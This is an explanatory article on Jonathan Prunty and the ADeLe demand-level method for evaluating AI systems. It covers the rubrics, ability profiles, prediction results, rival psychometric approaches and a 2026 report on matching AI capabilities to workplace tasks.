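# Jonathan Prunty and demand-level evaluation: predicting where AI systems will succeed or fail

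## Prunty's role and the case for measuring what tasks demand

Jonathan Prunty is a cognitive scientist at the University of Cambridge who designs cognitive tests for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Prunty is one of 26 researchers who proposed demand-level evaluation. The tester scores every question for how much of each ability it requires, estimates how much of each ability a given system has, and compares the two. The aim is to explain why a system fails on one question and predict whether it will succeed on a new one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which the journal *Nature* published on 1 April 2026. An earlier version with the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) went online as a preprint on 9 March 2025.

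Prunty works in the Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge's profile page *Jonathan Prunty*, Prunty completed a first degree in cognitive science, a master's in neuroscience and a doctorate in developmental psychology, then held research posts at the University of Kent in cognitive psychology and the economics of health and social care. But a University of Cambridge course page, *Dr Jonathan Prunty*, lists the doctorate as cognitive neuropsychology. Prunty's publications range from how people detect faces to how intuitive reasoning compares in humans and language models.

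The same course page lists the *Nature* paper as "Prunty et al.", but Lexin Zhou is the first author and Prunty the tenth. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author says Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo led the work. Prunty later led an August 2026 report that applies the paper's idea to choosing workplace tasks for AI.

### The trouble with average scores

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions, and developers usually report the share that a system gets right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Someone who knows only that score cannot tell which problems the model will miss, even when, as Zhou and colleagues note in their preprint, one problem is plainly very easy and another very hard. They also cannot assume the model would score the same on a different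 set of mathematics problems, because the score depends on the difficulty of the questions as much as on the system.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, and four benchmarks that, by their account, are all presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. A researcher could cite the highest score as proof that language models reason, or the lowest as proof that they do not. Zhou and colleagues argue that the benchmarks require very different amounts of reasoning, and that GPQA also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge.

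### From rubrics to ability profiles

The method starts from 18 rubrics. Each rubric describes in ordinary language how much of one ability an instance can require, from 0 (none) to 5+ (a great deal), with three example instances at each level. An instance's score on a rubric is its demand level for that ability. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, uses a separate scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Dimensions |
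|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking processes; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
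| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |
| Separate measure | unguessability |

The team developed the cognitive scales, called "primordial" in the preprint and "elemental" in the *Nature* text, from a taxonomy that earlier researchers had used to study AI in the workplace. It split a broad ability in two when it could think of tasks that needed one part but not the other. A single question can have very different levels on different scales. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it. A question about where she will look may be at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

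Atypicality, volume and unguessability measure what makes questions easy or hard for reasons unrelated to thinking. A system may answer a common question from memory, so atypicality rates how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere. Volume follows the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one, though the arithmetic is no more demanding. Unguessability is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% on a question with four options.

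Zhou and colleagues want a given level to mean the same on every scale, so that a 4 in logic is comparable with a 4 in chemistry. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, which means practically everyone at level 1, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in ten thousand at level 5. They based the rule on education statistics, with the five knowledge levels running roughly from elementary school to graduate study, and then extended it to the other scales. They also treat the scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice the demand of level 3, though a rule of thumb is weak support for this. The preprint presents the matter as settled, but the *Nature* text adds that future work could calibrate the scales properly.

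To apply the rubrics, the team gathered 20 benchmarks, mostly from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences, and filtered them to 16,108 instances. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then scored every instance once for each rubric, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. The instances and their 289,944 scores make up the battery called ADeLe, for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels.

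Five authors, not including Prunty, checked a sample of 900 instances by hand, with three people scoring each. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. After they discussed their larger disagreements, GPT-4o's scores agreed with their consensus at an average of 0.86. The lowest agreement was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. This is decent evidence that people and a language model apply the rubrics in much the same way, although all of those people worked on the project. It does not show that the levels are correct, and Zhou and colleagues say in the preprint that no ground truth exists for them.

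A benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its instances fall at each level of each scale. It comes from annotation alone, so no system has to take the test. Zhou and colleagues use these profiles to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its demand levels for that ability average at least 2 with a standard deviation of at least 1, and specific if its average stays below 2 on everything it does not claim to test. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. A set of Chinese civil service examination questions, described as a test of logical reasoning, varied enough in its demands for applied and social science knowledge but not in its demands for logic. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, was sensitive mainly to attention, which here means finding the relevant figures in a long patient note. Zhou and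 colleagues chose the cut-offs themselves, and looser ones would pass more benchmarks, but mismatches like these between label and content are hard to explain by the choice of cut-off.

Measuring a system takes more work, because almost no instance calls on a single ability. Covering every combination of six levels on 19 dimensions would take 6^19 instances, around 600 trillion. The team therefore looks at one dimension at a time. For dimension *i* at level *l*, it keeps an instance only if its demand on *i* is exactly *l* and no other demand exceeds *l*. The supplement to Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) gives an example with three instances that each require level 2 at identifying relevant information. The team keeps the first, whose highest demand is 2, and drops the second, which has demands at level 3. It also drops the third, a clinical question about a 58-year-old man, because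 the question requires level 5 knowledge of applied sciences, and a system that got it wrong would most likely have lacked the medical knowledge. The rule allows ties, so an instance at level 4 on both logic and chemistry counts towards the curves for both.

For each dimension the team then plots the system's success rate against the demand level and fits a falling S-shaped curve,

p(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *a*))),

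where *d* is the demand level, *s* is the steepness and *a* is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. That halfway point is the ability level. An ability of 4 therefore does not mean that the system can do level-4 questions. It means that the system gets about half of them right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. In practice the authors compute the area under the curve from zero upwards, which nearly equals *a* when the curve starts close to 100% and which can never be negative. For weak models the two part company: a shallow curve with *s* = 1 and *a* = 1 has an area of about 1.3.

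The fit also assumes that the curve falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, harder than any question in the battery, and gives that point half the total weight. This matters little for a model that already fails at level 5. The best models tested still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so their ability levels above 5 are extrapolations.

The team drew up ability profiles, each made up of 18 ability levels, for 15 language models ranging from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Knowledge rose mainly with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and quantitative reasoning. To the authors' surprise, they also did better at mind modelling, though that result is based on only around 300 instances. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger systems have since appeared and urges others to adopt and extend the method.

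### Two worked examples

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues give a simple example of how the ability and demand profiles work together. A system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and meets an instance with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than it needs of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second ability is at level 2 and the instance requires level 4. The method predicts failure because of this shortfall. It also implies that a stronger second ability, or an instance that required less of it, should change the result.

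Here the large surplus on the third ability does not make up for the shortfall on the second. That is reasonable for logic and chemistry, but less so when a task can be done in two ways, as when a person recognises a friend by face or by voice. The prediction is also probabilistic. Two levels above the halfway point, the chance of success is below one half, by an amount that depends on how steep the curve is.

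The *Nature* text gives a real example. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K instance requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, so the model is likely to succeed. OlymMATH Hard requires levels of about 4 and sometimes 5, so success is less likely. If the model's quantitative reasoning fell to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower the score sharply.

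The other example concerns Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and shows the reason for separating ability from performance. After instances dominated by other demands are discarded, 3,785 remain for knowledge of the natural sciences. The model answers 62% of them correctly, and its success rate falls to 50% at demand level 4.3, which is its ability score. Putting 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 instances into the test would lower its average to below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

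The arithmetic is correct, but the example favors the method because it uses copies of old questions, which cannot change the success rate at their level. New level-5 questions could change both that rate and the ability estimate if they were harder than the old ones in a way the rubric doesn't measure. The estimate's stability therefore depends on how well the rubrics capture difficulty.

### The rival: let the data choose the dimensions

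Psychologists have an older method, factor analysis, for finding out what a set of tests measures without starting from a list of abilities. The researcher takes a table of scores, with a row for each subject and a column for each test, and looks for a few hidden variables that would account for the correlations between columns. Item response theory (IRT) does something similar with single questions. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is an S-shaped function of the subject's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the researcher estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the right and wrong answers. ADeLe uses the same S-shaped curve but takes the difficulty from a rubric, before anyone has answered the question.

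Hernández-Orallo, the last author of the *Nature* paper, had earlier used the rival approach. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), he, Ryan Burnell and others applied factor analysis to language models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The method did not require them to specify these factors in advance. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension accounted for a third of the variance that the tests shared and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

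By comparison, the ADeLe battery's 18 scales look excessive, particularly as some are strongly correlated. Demands for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction correlate with demands for metacognition and logical reasoning, in two cases above 0.8. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, written by an ADeLe co-author, grants that 18 dimensions may seem like too many and that factor analysis is the right way to get a small, uncorrelated set. Burnell and colleagues, however, allowed their factors to correlate and found that they did. IRT has a further advantage, which *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, in that it estimates difficulty from respondents' actual results. A question that every system gets wrong could still be rated easy under a rubric, but not under IRT fitted to those systems' results.

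Zhou and colleagues reply that all such results are "populational", meaning that they depend on which systems and benchmarks are included. The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis detects an ability only through differences between subjects, so an ability that every model of a generation has, or that every model lacks, does not show up. Human populations are stable enough that this matters little, but the population of AI models turns over every few months. Before models routinely used long chains of reasoning, the reasoning scales might have separated them poorly, and an analyst who let the data determine which scales to keep could have dropped the reasoning scales just before they became informative.

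The same objection applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by using IRT to put many models on a single scale. The team argues that this scale shifts when new models or benchmarks are added. Standard IRT also cannot make predictions about a question that no one has yet answered, because it has no difficulty estimate for it. An extension called the linear logistic test model, the method closest to ADeLe, solves this problem by computing difficulty from a question's listed demands. But it gives each subject a single ability rather than a profile, and it still estimates its parameters from the whole population.

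Zhou and colleagues note in the supplement that a few dimensions are usually enough for people because human abilities correlate strongly, and that a 50-question test could not support many more. A language model can answer 16,000 questions, so its test could support more dimensions.

The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence that it has already disrupted results for language models is thinner than the *Nature* paper suggests. The paper's main evidence is that Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while David Ilić, working only months apart, found a single general one. It says that both studies used the same factor-analytic methodology. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the earlier study as exploratory and the later one, by Ilić and Gilles Gignac, as confirmatory, and reports that the later study settled on two factors. It adds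 that Burnell and colleagues' model fitted less well than social scientists normally accept, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to their small sample. Different methods, a small sample and different benchmarks could each have produced the disagreement without any change in the models, and the ADeLe Team itself lists narrow sets of benchmarks as a second cause.

Unlike IRT, ADeLe calculates a system's ability level from that system's answers alone, but its results still depend partly on the test battery. Zhou and colleagues concede that their rule for discarding instances makes the curves depend on how demands correlate in the battery. The battery also depends on the models available when it was built, because the team rejected benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's standard already scored above 75%.

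*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used knowledge benchmark, takes a position between the two camps. It objects that exploratory methods derive the dimensions from the analysis and interpret them afterwards, so the data can never reject them. It proposes fixing the dimensions beforehand, as ADeLe does, and then testing that structure against the response data. Zhou and colleagues test their 18 scales differently. They accept that a rubric people can understand must also help predict which instances a system will get right.

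## Does the method predict success on unfamiliar tasks?

Zhou and colleagues tested the demand levels by using them to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer each question correctly. For each model, they trained an assessor, a separate program that estimates the model's chance of success on a question without running the model on it. They compared these estimates with the model's actual results, first on familiar tasks and then on tasks and benchmarks that they had kept out of the training data. The main figures below come from the preprint. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives the same figures for the variant assessors and the same score of 0.88 for the main assessor on GPT-4o.

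### How the test works

The main assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and whose predictions are combined by voting. Its only inputs are an instance's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. A second random forest instead uses the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The third assessor is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta that the team fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question.

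To test predictions on familiar tasks, the team split the battery into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted results on the tenth, repeating this for each part. It then ran a harder test that held out whole tasks (the battery has 63), and a still harder one that held out whole benchmarks (it has 20).

Two measures describe how well an assessor performs. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures ranking. It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

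Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual success rates. The team sorted the predictions into ten bands of equal width and compared the average prediction in each band with the share of questions the model answered correctly. If the assessor's predictions in a band averaged 80% and the model succeeded on 70% of the questions, the gap for that band is 0.1. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

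A method can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would give almost no calibration error on familiar tasks, but an AUROC of only 0.5, because identical predictions cannot rank questions by how likely the model is to succeed.

### What the assessors achieved

The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more. Each cell shows AUROC, then ECE.

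| Test questions | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.011 | 0.84 / 0.043 | 0.81 / 0.032 |
| Held-out tasks | 0.81 / 0.022 | 0.79 / 0.075 | 0.74 / 0.047 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.037 | 0.69 / 0.121 | 0.48 / 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama does. They rank them slightly better on held-out tasks and better by a wider margin on held-out benchmarks, where they outperform it for all 15 models. Their calibration error is less than a third of the fine-tuned model's in every setting. Training on the demand levels took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, not counting GPT-4o's annotation of the battery, while the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

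An assessor trained on word embeddings does worse than chance on held-out benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.40, so it tends to rank failures above successes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to features that correlate with success only in the training benchmarks. For instance, if the chemistry questions in training were hard, the assessor would predict too low a chance of success on an easy chemistry question in a new benchmark.

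Neither baseline is very strong. The embeddings come from GloVe, a 2014 method, and Llama-3.1-8B is a far weaker model than GPT-4o, which annotated every question. Part of the demand levels' advantage may therefore come from using a stronger model to process the questions, rather than from the rubrics.

### Predicting from the ability profile alone

The random forest never uses a model's ability levels. It learns directly from demand levels and past results, so its success supports the rubrics more than the profiles. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues has a more direct test of the profiles, a formula that needs no training. For each scale *i* it takes the model's ability *a* and the instance's demand *d* and computes

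σ(*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

This gives 18 separate chances of success. The formula adds the chance *g* of a lucky guess and combines all 19 values in a generalised mean,

*S* = [ (1/19) (Σ σ(*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)^*r* + *g*^*r*) ]^(1/*r*).

The parameter *r* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At *r* = 1 the formula is a plain average, and a large surplus in one ability offsets a shortfall in another. As *r* falls, the lowest values weigh more, and at *r* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Of the three settings the team reports, *r* = 0.25 had the highest AUROC, at 0.76, compared with 0.74 for each of the others. Strengths therefore seem to compensate for weaknesses to a limited degree.

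The AUROC of 0.76 is respectable for a formula with no training, but the formula's calibration error is 0.106, about ten times the random forest's on familiar tasks. The ability levels also came from the same battery, so this is an easier test than predicting held-out benchmarks. When the team applied the same formula to two older classifications of tasks, its AUROC was at most 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational goals into six levels, and 0.67 with a scheme of six kinds of generative task. The ADeLe scales evidently measure some aspect of difficulty that these coarser schemes don't.

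*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives one reason a profile predicts less well than a trained assessor. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, and is given a question that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. It will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low. But formal science is the question's highest demand, so the failure lowers the model's formal science score and leaves its natural science score unchanged. The random forest avoids this problem because it uses all the demands together.

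### Are 18 scales too many?

Some of the scales are strongly correlated, so the assessor may not need all of them. Zhou and colleagues retrained it on the six most informative values: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar tasks, but on held-out benchmarks it was 0.74 with six values and 0.75 with all 19. Merging related scales into 11 broad ones also gave 0.75.

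On this evidence, the extra scales add little to prediction on new benchmarks. But the comparison makes the short list look better than it should, because the team chose the six values using the whole battery, including the benchmarks it later held out. The team's main reply is that different models need different lists. Logical reasoning is the second most important value for the Llama models but is not in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models, where knowledge of natural sciences ranks fourth.

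Correlation between demands is a bigger problem for explaining failures than for predicting them. If two demands nearly always rise together, an assessor can predict equally well from either, but nobody can tell which one made the model fail.

Another variant used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, the three scales that don't measure cognitive ability or subject knowledge. It reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, which suggests that rarity, length and answer format account for a good part of what makes benchmark questions hard. On held-out benchmarks it fell to 0.64, while the other 16 scales reached 0.73, so the cognitive and knowledge scales provide most of the predictive power on unfamiliar tasks.

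### Weaker predictions for reasoning models

On unfamiliar tasks, the method's predictions generally worsen more for models that reason at length before answering than for models that do not. For o1, AUROC falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on held-out benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it falls only from 0.88 to 0.83. AUROC falls by 0.13 or more for five of the six reasoning models, but does not fall by as much as 0.10 for any of the other nine.

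The lead over the fine-tuned Llama shrinks too. On held-out benchmarks it averages 0.08 for the nine ordinary models and 0.02 for the six reasoning models, and it is less than 0.01 for o1. In the *Nature* abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that their scales "robustly predict AI performance for new task instances". That description is fair for GPT-4o but generous for o1. Calibration holds up better, with an error of 0.015 for o1 on held-out benchmarks. But o1 answers 84% of the battery correctly, and an assessor can be well calibrated for such a model while predicting poorly which questions it will miss.

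The preprint offers two explanations for the weaker predictions on new benchmarks. The 63 tasks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, so leaving out a benchmark can leave the assessor with nothing similar to learn from. The battery also has too few extremely hard questions to challenge the best models. Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks. They present this as a hypothesis, and the preprint does not test it by filling the gaps.

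The shortage of hard questions cannot by itself explain the weaker predictions on unfamiliar tasks, because the same battery supports an AUROC of 0.85 for o1 on familiar tasks. It could contribute if coverage is so uneven that leaving out one benchmark removes most of the hard questions of a certain kind. Alternatively, reasoning models may fail for reasons that the 19 values do not measure. On familiar tasks, the assessor could then identify a benchmark by its typical demands and learn how often the model fails there, without learning any general rule about why. Adding harder and more varied questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

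The authors propose to extend the scales by rescoring everything now at level 5 or above with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10 and beyond. They would also add questions from very hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page, *ADeLe v1.0*, presents the first version of the battery.

A stronger model would leave the assessor fewer failures to learn from, and grading mistakes would make up a larger share of the recorded failures. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and o1 failed on only about 2,500 instances even though the team ran it at its low setting for reasoning effort. When the team checked 100 graded answers by hand, 98 of the grades were right.

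*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* extends the results to 21 models. On every group of scales, at least one model now scores above 5, and ability levels above 5 are extrapolations. The paper reuses scores from the ADeLe team and does not retrain the assessors, so it does not independently replicate the predictions.

### A language model as annotator

GPT-4o annotates the questions, is one of the 15 models under test, and grades answers alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A critic could object that the method's predictions about language models are circular because the demand levels merely record what is hard for language models.

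In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) reply that the roles are separate, since the annotating model only applies a rubric that contains the judgement of human experts. They say this partly mitigates the concern, which is about right. A written rubric limits the annotator's discretion, but a model that misunderstands a question may still misjudge what the question requires.

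If GPT-4o's annotations reflected difficulties specific to GPT-4o, they should predict its success much better than that of other models. In the preprint's results on held-out benchmarks, predictions based on the annotations score 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-405B, which had no part in the annotation. GPT-4o is the most predictable model on familiar tasks, but this is also true for the two assessors that don't use demand levels. Its grades may be more reliable, since the team discarded instances on which the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer.

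This does not rule out a bias that all language models share. Such a bias would not harm prediction, because the assessor has to match real right and wrong answers wherever its inputs come from. It would weaken the claim that the levels describe demands in terms people can recognise. The evidence for that claim is the hand check by five of the authors. Before discussion, their agreement ranged from 0.70 for social sciences and humanities to 0.91 for three scales, including attention.

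Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average agreement with the annotators' consensus was 0.86, but they describe this figure as a measure of how closely the ratings match in one passage and as a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every question one level too hard. They also report that some questions lay beyond the annotators' expertise, which makes human agreement a weaker check on the hardest material.

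### How unfamiliar were the held-out benchmarks?

The 20 benchmarks come from only nine sources, and 14 of them share a source with at least one other. Six are tests of reasoning about time from a collection called TimeBench, and four are exams from another called AGIEval. When the team holds out one of the TimeBench tests, the assessor may already have trained on several others from TimeBench.

The selection rules also made the benchmarks similar to one another. The team kept only text questions with one objectively correct answer that a language model could check. They excluded tasks that called for long passages or had several valid answers, which include much ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues reply that evaluation already goes wrong on simple benchmarks, and that the problem must be solved there before moving to more realistic tests.

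Prunty and colleagues argue that organisations should care more about predictability than average reliability, since a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to supervise than a stronger one that fails at random. They also expect real tasks to be more complex and varied than test questions, and to combine demands in ways that no test has covered. According to the *Nature* paper, an assessor has the least evidence for its predictions under those conditions.

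## Can the method guide deployment at work? Prunty's 2026 report

The August 2026 report on workplace tasks is the fullest statement of Prunty's own view. An organisation that adopts AI must decide which tasks to give to AI, which to leave to people and which to split between them, but it can test a system on only a fraction of the work. Prunty and colleagues propose measuring what AI systems can do, asking employees what their work requires, and combining the results into a suitability score for each system on each activity. The scores can help an organisation choose what to pilot, but they do not predict how often a system will succeed.

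The authors acknowledge support from Accenture, a technology consulting company. C2D3's *Research Assistant/Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2023), a job notice from a Cambridge data science centre, describes a two-year project with Accenture to match the abilities of AI systems to those that jobs require of people. According to a later notice for the same project, the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)* (2024), the work should help show which roles are really at risk of automation. Accenture has an obvious commercial use for such a tool, so independent tests of it are more important.

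### Why predictability comes first

Prunty and colleagues explain their approach with a high-jump analogy. A coach who knows only that an athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts can say little about the next jump, because the figure depends on how high the bars were. If the coach knows that the athlete clears two metres and reliably fails above it, they can easily predict failure at three metres. Prunty and colleagues admit that the analogy is simplistic. A work task makes several demands at once, and AI systems rarely go from certain success to certain failure at a single level of demand.

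They argue that predictability matters because an organisation can plan around failures it foresees. Suppose one system completes 80% of a firm's tasks and fails only on those that need long-range planning. The firm can give those tasks to its staff and leave the rest to the system. Suppose another completes 95%, but its failures follow no pattern. The firm must then either check everything, which uses up much of the time saved, or accept that one result in twenty will be wrong and not know which.

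The argument draws on *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by Lexin Zhou, Lucy Cheke and others, which imagines six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger could tell in advance when to trust them. The failures of two more depend on both conditions together, and those of the last two show no simple pattern. The example supports using predictability to choose between equally capable systems. Both sets of authors would also give up some performance for predictability. Whether that is wise depends on how much performance is lost and whether anyone else can do the work that the system cannot.

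In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton independently reach a similar preference. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering, where a machine that fails in expected ways is preferable to one that fails rarely but without warning. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works on its own.

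The two groups also measure predictability differently. Rabanser and colleagues ask an agent how confident it is after it finishes a task, then compare its stated confidence with the results. This can help a user decide whether to accept a piece of work. Prunty and colleagues want to know whether to assign the work at all, so they need a prediction before the system starts.

The Princeton results point to a limit on any prediction from task demands. The team ran 15 models as agents, with access to tools, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, repeating each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently, and many did worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The task's demands were the same each time, so demand levels could at best predict the odds of success, not which runs would fail.

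### From test answers to capabilities

Prunty and colleagues wrote rubrics for a new set of 18 capabilities instead of reusing the *Nature* paper's 18 dimensions. The capabilities come from psychology and cognitive science and include several kinds of memory, planning, theory of mind and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). Employers take these for granted in any adult applicant. An AI system may know far more facts than any person and still lack one of these abilities, so Prunty and colleagues argue that nobody should assume that a machine has them.

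GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each scored instances from 22 existing benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5 for every capability, and the team averaged the two models' scores. The scores had almost no rank correlation for attention and inhibitory control (0.09) or for prospective memory (−0.03), which means remembering to do what one had planned, so the team dropped both capabilities. For the other 16, correlations ranged from 0.38 for mental simulation to 0.81 for theory of mind.

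The lower end of that range is weak. The authors defend the weaker scales by noting that the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of instances. But the ratings were also that close on 79% and 82% of instances for the two capabilities the team rejected, so the 74% figure is little reassurance. Because both raters were language models, their agreement also does not show that people would apply the new rubrics the same way.

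Many of the 16 remaining demands rose and fell together across the battery, so it was hard to tell which one had caused a failure. The team merged the most closely correlated ones, leaving eight dimensions and 19,535 instances. No instance reaches level 5 on any merged dimension, and few reach level 4.

To estimate capabilities, the team uses a Bayesian model. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each capability, then narrows the range using the system's right and wrong answers. The central quantity is the margin, which is capability minus demand:

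*m*ₖ = *c*ₖ − *d*ₖ.

Here *c*ₖ is the system's capability on dimension *k*, on a logarithmic scale, and *d*ₖ is the instance's demand level. The model combines the margins on the *K* dimensions that the instance requires into one number,

*z* = *α* − (1/*τ*) log[(1/*K*) Σ e^(−*τm*ₖ)],

and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The intercept *α* shifts every prediction up or down. The "pooling temperature" *τ* sets how much the weakest margin counts. Near zero, the formula averages the margins, and a strength can make up fully for a weakness. At very high values, only the weakest margin matters. The authors call this rule a soft minimum and set *τ* to 1.

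Suppose a system has capabilities of 4 and 2 and an instance demands levels 2 and 3, so the margins are 2 and −1. With *τ* = 1 and *α* = 0, the average of e^(−2) and e^1 is about 1.43, so *z* is −0.36 and the chance of success is about 41%. Simply averaging the margins would give 62%, and using only the smaller one would give 27%.

The newer model improves on the *Nature* paper's ability levels, which can lead evaluators to attribute a failure to the wrong ability. It uses all the demands together, so evaluators can attribute the failure to whichever margin is lowest.

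### A test on simulated systems

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tested the model on 20 simulated ones. They gave each system a known profile, generated its answers to the battery, and checked whether the model could recover the profile from the answers. The model was good at estimating where each system was stronger or weaker than its own average, with a correlation of 0.92 between the true and estimated values.

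Recovering the overall level was harder. In the example above, raising both capabilities by 1 and lowering *α* to −1 leaves the chance of success at 41%, so no amount of test data can distinguish higher capabilities from a higher intercept. The correlation between true and estimated levels was only 0.12 when the team estimated a separate intercept for each system, but 0.98 when it used one intercept for all of them.

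Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the shared intercept makes a system's overall level depend on which other systems are in the analysis, so adding or removing one may shift the scale. The workplace version therefore loses part of the independence from other systems that Zhou and colleagues count as an advantage of their method.

The simulation also used the same rules to generate and interpret the answers, including a common intercept and the same value of *τ*. The authors say this shows only that the procedure is internally consistent. They chose *τ* = 1 because it gave the best result for the hardest dimension to recover. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, compared their settings for compensation against real models' answers. It is still an open question whether real systems combine their abilities as the soft minimum assumes.

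### Six systems

The team then profiled three Google models and three from OpenAI. All three OpenAI models are small, so the results are a poor basis for comparing the companies. The table gives estimated capabilities on the logarithmic scale.

| Dimension | Capabilities merged into it | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | none | 5.59 | 2.95 to 6.34 |
| Social cognition | theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy | 4.08 | 2.59 to 4.79 |
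| Language | none | 4.02 | 2.22 to 5.03 |
| Information integration and control | working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; perception and pattern recognition | 3.70 | 2.21 to 5.06 |
| Episodic memory (events) | none | 3.23 | 2.67 to 4.51 |
| Action planning and simulation | planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning and navigation | 1.99 | 0.03 to 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | causal reasoning; functional perception | 1.22 | −0.51 to 2.05 |
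| Object permanence | none | 0.29 | −0.34 to 1.58 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the systems have remarkably similar profiles, with strengths in knowledge, language and social understanding and weaknesses in reasoning about objects and actions. The profiles are mostly similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is far behind the others on factual memory and ahead of them on object permanence. On planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than four levels above GPT-4o mini.

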